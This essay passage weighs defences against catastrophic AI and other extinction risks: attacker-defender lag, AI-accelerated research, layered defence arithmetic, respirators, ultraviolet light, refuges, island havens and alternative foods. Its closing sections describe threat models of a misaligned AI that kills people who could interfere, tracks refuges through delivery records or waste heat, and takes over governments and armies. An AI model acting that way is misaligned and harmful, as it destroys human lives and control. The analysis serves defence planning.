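The table gives four invented cases, in months. A negative lag means that the defenders started before anybody had a dangerous AI.

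| Case | L | D | A | Defences are ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow attack | 6 | 24 | 36 | 6 months early |
| Fast attack | 6 | 24 | 12 | 18 months late |
| Fast attack, no lag | 0 | 24 | 12 | 12 months late |
| Fast attack, defences begun two years ahead | −24 | 24 | 12 | 12 months early |

Davidson has the first case in mind, and the dates in *AI 2027* partly support him. About two and a half years pass between the arrival of superintelligence and the attack, so a rival six months behind would have two years to install defences. Kokotajlo would reply that no such rival is left by then. Then L has no finite value, and it doesn't matter how slowly the attacker builds its factories.

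Eliminating the lag isn't enough when an attack is fast and the defences are slow to build, as the third case shows. A head start works better, if designing the defences doesn't require a superintelligence. Yudkowsky is most sceptical about getting that head start. Without having read Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. He added that even after COVID-19, governments neither stopped risky research on viruses nor invested heavily in defences against the next pandemic.

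His examples are fair, but cybersecurity has since provided some counterexamples. When Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover thousands of unknown software flaws, it gave technology vendors access first instead of releasing the model to the public, so that vendors could find and fix the flaws in their own products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government has also tried frontier models in its own cyber defence. In both cases the defence was software, which takes weeks or months to deploy. Refitting the world's buildings would take much longer and cost far more, and no government has started.

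### The lag at the end of 2026

The leading companies look closer together than in *AI 2027*. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a new scenario written at the start of 2026, puts two rivals only one month behind the leading company. This smaller gap helps Buterin's argument if at least one of the three companies builds an AI that people can trust.

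Open-weight models are further behind, but they have been catching up. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI warned that the gap might not predict how soon open models would match the larger jumps in ability that began with Mythos Preview. The comparison also leaves out companies' best internal models, which are stronger than the ones they have released.

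A shorter gap between frontier and open-weight models helps a hospital check its own software with a capable model, but it helps a criminal break in just as much. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass the safeguards on open models, and reports the institute's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

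A lag of a given number of months also matters more when progress is faster. AISI measures a model's cyber skill by the length of the tasks it can complete reliably, based on how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, an AI six months ahead of its rival can handle tasks 2.4 times as long. If progress became twice as fast, the same lead would let it handle tasks 5.9 times as long.

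Progress at Anthropic may already have sped up by about that much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

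The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Buterin wrote that his arguments become more convincing the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, so by his own standard this result weakens them.

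It also makes the lead harder to judge from outside. If AI does much of the research, the company with the best AI improves fastest, and a one-month lead could grow to several months before competitors noticed. If competitors get similar help from their own models, the lead could just as well stay the same. METR studied only one company, so its results don't show which is happening.

### The lead as a policy choice

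Buterin thinks governments and companies can widen or narrow the leading AI's lead over others. In *AI 2027*, humanity's only hope is to ensure the leading AI is benevolent. Buterin would also prevent any AI from getting so far ahead that everything depends on its goodwill. He therefore opposes racing to beat China and favours wide access to AI, including open models. He still wants to slow the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and to continue work on alignment.

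Releasing a model openly narrows the lead by helping everyone who is behind, including people who want to do harm. A treaty limiting the most advanced hardware would hold back whoever is ahead without giving anyone a new capability, so it seems safer, provided that governments can enforce it. Buterin mainly worries that armed forces would demand an exemption. The treaty would then slow down hospitals and software companies while military AI continued to advance, increasing the lag that matters most, between civilian and military AI.

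Like Buterin, Kokotajlo opposes building a single dominant AI and accepts that hostility to open models can be risky. They differ on whether defence should mainly mean "armoring the sheep" or "hunting the wolves", in Buterin's terms. Kokotajlo prefers armour where it is feasible, but points out that society deals with murder mostly by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armour all day. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case, in which weaker AIs may be misaligned without disaster but the strongest must be aligned. He wants countries to regulate the development of superintelligence together, which he thinks could work even if attack generally beats defence.

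## Resilience measures aimed at preventing human extinction

Buterin wants his defences to stop an attack before it kills most people. Other resilience measures are designed for a disaster that has already gone global. They include refuges, stockpiles of protective equipment and ways to produce food without sunlight, and are meant to ensure that some people survive and can rebuild. Critics who say that resilience addresses only moderate harms tend to leave out these measures, which are aimed directly at preventing extinction.

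### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that a disaster must get through before it kills everybody. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, and response keeps it from becoming global. The third layer is humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe. The paper calls this layer "resilience", but "survival layer" is a clearer name, because societal resilience in the usual sense also includes most of the response layer and even some of the prevention layer, such as DNA screening.

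Let c be the chance that a threat gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then causes extinction. The total chance of extinction is

p = c × g × e.

If these chances are 10%, 20% (g) and 5% (e), multiplying them gives an extinction risk of 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves the risk, so lowering e to 2.5% reduces it to 0.05%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times each chance could be halved, rather than how many percentage points it could fall. Taking five points off e would eliminate the risk, while taking five points off g would reduce it by only a quarter. Because the easiest improvements in any layer run out, they think a large budget should usually be spread across all three.

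When a layer of defence is almost certain to fail, halving its chance of failure is usually hard. The damage from a large asteroid impact, for example, is global almost at once, which is a reason to spend nothing on response and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food. With a misaligned superintelligence, the layer almost certain to fail may be survival after the catastrophe has become global. If the chance of extinction at that point is 95%, a programme that lowers it to 90% cuts the total risk of extinction by only about 5%.

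A small proportional cut in a large risk can be worth more than halving a small one. Suppose that for the superintelligence c is 10% and g is 90%. Lowering e from 95% to 90% then reduces the total from 8.55% to 8.1%. This fall of 0.45 percentage points is nine times the reduction from halving e in the first example. The halving rule compares layers of defence against one threat, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how to divide money between threats.

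### Costs and shared causes

The rule also does not account for cost. In the superintelligence example, halving c would lower the total by about 4.3 points, 9.5 times as much as the improvement in survival would. Prevention is therefore more cost-effective unless it costs more than 9.5 times as much, which could happen if prevention requires a worldwide treaty and the alternative is a few bunkers.

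A single cause that defeats several layers is a more serious problem. Suppose an analyst derives the figures of 10%, 20% and 5% from ordinary disasters, but one threat in 100 comes from an attacker who can defeat every layer. The total risk is then about 1.1%, eleven times the analyst's estimate. The formula still holds, but the true value of e is 37% rather than 5%, because a third of the disasters that get past prevention and response come from this attacker. Halving the chance that an ordinary disaster kills everybody now lowers the total risk by less than 5%. As in the separate-source model, most of the risk comes from the threat that the defences don't affect.

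Measures can also help one layer and harm another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but delay research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such trade-offs.

### Whether earlier layers deserve more money

Vasco Grilo, in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, argues that prevention should probably get more money than response, and response more than survival. Grilo assumes that saving a life matters more when fewer people are left. If a disaster cuts the population tenfold, each life saved is worth ten times as much to humanity's future. But worse disasters are rarer. If the ratio of the population before to the population after follows a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the value of saving a life at a given ratio, multiplied by the probability density there, is proportional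 to

ratio × ratio^(−(a + 1)) = ratio^(−a).

The expected value of saving a life falls as disasters get worse. Grilo estimated the exponent *a*, which sets how fast it falls, from a forecasting tournament. Skilled forecasters in the tournament put the chance of a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at about 9%, and the chance of one leaving fewer than 5,000 people at 1%. These forecasts give an exponent of 0.15, which means that saving a life when the final population is a thousandth as large has about 35% of the expected value.

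Comparing exact severities weakens Grilo's argument, because any real measure works over a range of them. A refuge might save one life whenever a disaster cuts the population by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, while another measure might save one life whenever the factor is 10 to 100. With an exponent of 0.15, the worse disasters are about a third as likely, but a life saved in them is worth a thousand times as much. The refuge's expected value is therefore about 350 times as high, which reverses Grilo's conclusion.

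A commenter made a similar point about Grilo's figures for war. In a comparison of exact death tolls, preventing wars with 100 deaths looked 63,000 times as valuable as preventing wars with 100,000. When Grilo compared ranges instead, preventing wars with 10 to 100 deaths was only 251 times as valuable as preventing wars with 100,000 to a million. Preventing smaller wars is still more valuable because the exponent for wars is about 1.6. With an exponent below 1, preventing larger events is more valuable, provided that saving a life costs the same in large and small events.

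Cotton-Barratt objected that a Pareto curve for this ratio almost rules out extinction by assumption, and that a new technology could produce extreme outliers, or "dragon-kings", far above the curve. Grilo replied that deaths in the worst wars fall off faster than a power law, even though the data seem to contain a dragon-king. This is some evidence about wars, but little evidence about technologies that nobody has used yet.

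Cotton-Barratt accepts a better argument for Grilo's recommendation, which is that prevention and response also save people in disasters that would never have caused extinction. In the example with chances of 10%, 20% and 5%, suppose that a contained catastrophe kills a million people, a global one kills a billion and extinction kills 8 billion. Halving c from 10% to 5% then prevents 13.5 million expected deaths, while halving e from 5% to 2.5% prevents 3.5 million, although both halve the chance of extinction. Giving more weight to future generations narrows the gap.

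### Respirators and clean rooms

Protective equipment is the measure with the clearest costs. *The four pillars*, a biodefence plan from a team at the funder Open Philanthropy, builds on the fact that every pathogen has to enter the body, and the lungs are the hardest route to block. The team favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubbery masks with replaceable filters. A well-fitted one has a protection factor of at least 100, meaning it lets through at most 1% of particles. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks that filter air in both directions, the factors multiply to 10,000. In a typical workplace, somebody with measles infects at most about one person every four minutes. A 10,000-fold reduction would lower that to about one every four weeks.

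The masks would go to the people who keep power, water and hospitals running while everybody else stays at home. Estimates of their number in the United States range from 12 to 45 million. The team thinks that 30 million masks could cost under $500 million, or less than $17 each, compared with current prices of $20 to $80. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) proposed a first purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, or $50 each. At that price, 30 million would cost $1.5 billion. That is still small for a national defence programme, but the government bought only about 2.7 million masks in 2023 and 2024.

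Distributing masks may be harder than buying them. The team wants most critical workers to have a mask within 24 hours of an emergency, but one commenter doubted that the US emergency agency could manage this in a disaster that struck everywhere at once. Storing masks at workplaces would avoid much of the problem.

In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) also recommend respirators for vital workers and equipment that cleans their workplace air at a rate equivalent to 2.5 complete air changes an hour. They conclude that such defences are plausible even in near-worst-case pandemics. But they assume that officials would act quickly and most of the public would comply, and they describe their work as neither precise nor conclusive. Gifts from Open Philanthropy also helped fund their RAND study, so the two plans are not fully independent.

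Masks only help if people know when to wear them. To detect a pathogen that spreads unnoticed, Patel and colleagues would search every day for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater at ten major airports and in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. The Open Philanthropy team wants to detect any new pathogen by the time it has infected one person in 1,000. If infections double every three days, half the world would be infected about four weeks later.

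Mirror bacteria would be harder to keep out because they might live in soil and dust. Only a person's own mask would filter bacteria coming from the ground, so the protection factor would drop from 10,000 back to 100, and people would need clean places to eat and sleep. Finland and Switzerland have enough shelters for their citizens, but these would protect only about 0.2% of the world's population. The team suggests that households might build their own clean rooms, using a furnace fan to push air through a filter made from wall insulation. The idea is worth a few million dollars of research, but it shouldn't count as a defence until somebody tests it in ordinary houses.

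80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed the team's head, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, and reports that the team expects its full plan to cut the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by at least half. If such catastrophes account for a fifth of all extinction risk, halving that risk would reduce the total by a tenth. The team is not a neutral judge of its own plan, but even a tenth of the expected reduction would contradict the strong version of the critics' claim.

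### Ultraviolet light

*Inactivation Rates for Airborne Human Coronavirus* (2022) points out that germicidal ultraviolet light has the advantage over masks of not depending on decisions by the public. The most promising kind is far-UVC, which passes through microbes but not through the layer of dead cells on human skin or the film of tears on the eye. *Far-UVC light* (2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which a dose of 1.6 millijoules per square centimetre inactivated 95% of airborne influenza viruses. Virus survival falls exponentially with dose, so twice that dose should inactivate 99.75%. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) tested far-UVC in a more realistic setting.

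The review *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (2025) calls the evidence strong for both far-UVC and triethylene glycol, a vapour that kills airborne germs. Because questions remain about the long-term safety of both, it recommends that places where people spend much of their day use air cleaners and ordinary ultraviolet lamps that shine across the top of the room.

Ultraviolet light mainly strengthens the response layer, by slowing an outbreak while buildings still have electricity. It would do little for scattered survivors after the power failed. The cost of protecting a whole country with ultraviolet lamps is much less certain than the cost of stockpiling masks, because the lamps must be installed before anyone knows where an outbreak will start.

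Better defences against disease could lead attackers to choose other weapons. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* welcomes this, because biological weapons are probably the most dangerous ones available to attackers with few resources. That seems right for a small terrorist group, but a superintelligence would have more alternatives.

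### Refuges and islands

A refuge is meant to keep a small group alive when everyone else may die. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and permanently occupied. Nick Beckstead argues that refuges would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. *Islands as refuges* reports that both concluded that most catastrophes are either too small for refuges to matter or too large for them to work.

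That conclusion weakens the case for refuges less than it seems to. In the example where e is 5%, refuges make no difference in 95 out of 100 global catastrophes, because somebody survives anyway. If they save a viable group in half of the remaining five, they still halve the risk of extinction. Beckstead's objection is stronger, because the benefit of a new refuge depends on how often it would keep people alive when every submarine and remote village fails to.

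Whole islands can be refuges too. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* scores island nations from 0 to 1 on their suitability as havens from a catastrophic pandemic, and ranks Australia first at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. Islands did relatively well during COVID-19. But *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Turchin and Green, 2019) points out that islands are exposed to tsunamis and to diseases that birds carry.

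An island also has to close its borders in time. Suppose it closes them as soon as one person in 1,000 worldwide is infected. If 1,000 randomly chosen travellers arrived the day before, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them brought the disease. Quarantining every arrival would help, but only if the quarantine lasted longer than the infection's silent phase.

Boyd and Wilson, who study islands as refuges, examined how island nations would fare in a nuclear winter. In their preliminary figures for the most severe scenario, only five of 38 island nations could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia could feed another 85 million people, but its military ties to the United States might make it a target in a nuclear war.

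New Zealand shows why food is not enough. It has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its refined fuel. Almost all its food moves by road, and only 1.2% of its vehicles are electric. It also depends on foreign parts and specialists for much of its machinery. Boyd and Wilson think that without trade, the country could slide back to something like 18th-century farming. Its exported milk powder could supply about 90% of its people's calories in a severe nuclear winter, but *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* concludes that frost-resistant crops alone could not feed everybody at current levels of production. Feeding the population would therefore depend heavily on keeping dairies and milk lorries running.

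*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on where people might survive nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and the loss of infrastructure. It found no place resilient to all of them. Australia came closest, though it would still need trade. The qualities that protect a country also conflict, since remote islands can shut out a disease but seldom have the factories to manage alone. Having different havens for different disasters would be safer than relying on the single best one.

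### Food without sunlight

In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could rise above the rain clouds, where nothing would wash it out. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that the smoke would spread around the world and block sunlight for several years. Boyd and Wilson cite a model in which 150 million tonnes of soot reduce food production by 97% in China and 99% in the United States. With 5 million tonnes, the losses are only 13% and 11%. Researchers still disagree about how much soot a war would produce.

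The engineer David Denkenberger and colleagues have spent years looking for foods that people could produce if sunlight were abruptly reduced. Candidates include seaweed, crops moved to warmer regions, fungi grown on wood, and protein from microbes that feed on methane. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that low-cost foods of this kind could make up adequate diets even in the most extreme food crises, without life-threatening deficiencies. Because it assumes that production would grow rapidly, it leaves open whether countries could organise this before people starved.

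Jehn and colleagues suggest that paper mills, breweries and biorefineries could switch to making food if engineers had designs ready and knew how to build quickly. Designs and pilot plants should cost far less than spare factories, but nobody can reliably price a national programme without knowing which foods the country could make and how soon. Microbial protein also needs working industry, so it would help less if the same war destroyed power grids. Seaweed and relocated crops need fewer machines but still need boats, seed and transport.

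### Plans to restart industry

People who survive with enough food may still lose the ability to make medicines, fuel or spare parts. Boyd and Wilson list possible measures, such as finding the components that a country can't replace, storing some of them, planning how to ration fuel, and rehearsing a complete halt to imports of refined fuel and parts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a plan for a power cut should not exist only on a computer.

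There is some precedent for fast conversion. American car factories made fighter planes in the Second World War, and companies quickly increased their output of disinfectant during COVID-19. But in both cases electricity, transport and most suppliers still worked. A chip factory can't be converted to make vaccines, and after a global collapse it might not even be able to make chips. The evidence that industry could restart is therefore much weaker than the evidence for respirators or ultraviolet light. Boyd and Wilson don't yet recommend anything on their list, because the ideas still need ranking and costing.

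AI could contribute to all the disasters these measures address, for instance by helping to design a pathogen, compromising a nuclear warning system, or attacking power grids in many countries at once. The table shows what each measure would cover.

| Measure | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Infrastructure collapse | Adversary that hunts survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respirators | Strong protection if the disease is airborne | Little help with cold or hunger | Keeps workers on the job if disease is the cause | Only against airborne pathogens |
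| Ultraviolet light | Slows airborne spread indoors | No | No, because it needs power | No |
| Underground refuges | Yes, if sealed before infection arrives | Yes, away from targets | Until supplies run out | Only while hidden |
| Island havens | Yes, if borders close in time | Some islands, if nobody attacks them | Partly, but fuel and parts run short | No, because everyone knows where they are |
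| Food without sunlight | If farming fails | Yes | Low-technology foods only | No |
| Plans to restart industry | Helps recovery | Helps recovery | Yes | No, because factories are easy to find |

### An adversary that hunts survivors

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a catastrophe an "agency risk" if somebody deliberately tries to reach everyone. One of their examples is an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such an AI could anticipate survival plans, whereas a virus reaches a refuge only if something carries it there.

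Suppose a society builds 20 refuges. If a pandemic has an independent 90% chance of getting into each one, it has only a 12% chance of reaching all 20. If a hostile AI has an independent 99% chance of finding each one, it has an 82% chance of finding them all. That would still be a worthwhile reduction from certainty, but the searches would hardly be independent. An AI that found one refuge through delivery records or waste heat could find the others the same way, and the chance of losing all 20 would then be close to 99%.

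Survivors also have to outlast the danger. A pandemic can end on its own, and smoke from a nuclear war clears after some years. But a hostile AI would still be there when people came out of hiding, and could have used the time to build more factories and sensors. Hiding would help only if something else stopped the AI in the meantime.

Some of these measures may be more useful before an AI has won. If its best weapon is a pathogen, respirators could keep soldiers, engineers and power-station staff working during the fight. In the superintelligence example, lowering g from 90% to 60% would cut the total risk by a third, while the improvement in survival would cut it by 5%. Whether respirators could lower g by nearly that much depends on whether the AI has other weapons ready, such as the drones in *AI 2027*.

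### Survival without recovery or control

A few thousand survivors would keep the species alive for a time, but they might never rebuild an industrial society, and a later disaster could wipe them out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the chance of such a permanent collapse as an open question, and the answer matters a great deal for what to fund. If 5% of global catastrophes killed everybody, and survivors never recovered from 10% of the others, then 14.5% of global catastrophes would end in extinction or permanent collapse. Refuges that halved the chance of extinction would lower this figure to about 12%, while plans that halved the chance of failed recovery would lower it to just under 10%. If nearly every group of survivors would rebuild anyway, refuges are the better investment.

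Avoiding extinction and rebuilding civilisation can require different places. A bunker might keep enough people alive to avoid extinction, but Australia would be a far better base for recovery because it has mines, universities and a large industrial workforce. Boyd and Wilson distinguish surviving on an island from restarting a technological civilisation there.

People can also permanently lose control of their future without dying. A misaligned AI might take over governments, armies and the economy but leave the population fed and healthy, because people were useful to it or not worth killing. Masks, lamps and food stores would not help, since no disease would spread and no harvest would fail. People in a refuge would be no freer than anyone else once they came out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that there are permanent losses other than extinction, but do not include them in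 their model.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the AI would kill everybody in half of those cases. Refuges that always worked would lower the chance of extinction from 5% to zero, but the chance that humanity permanently lost control would still be 10%.
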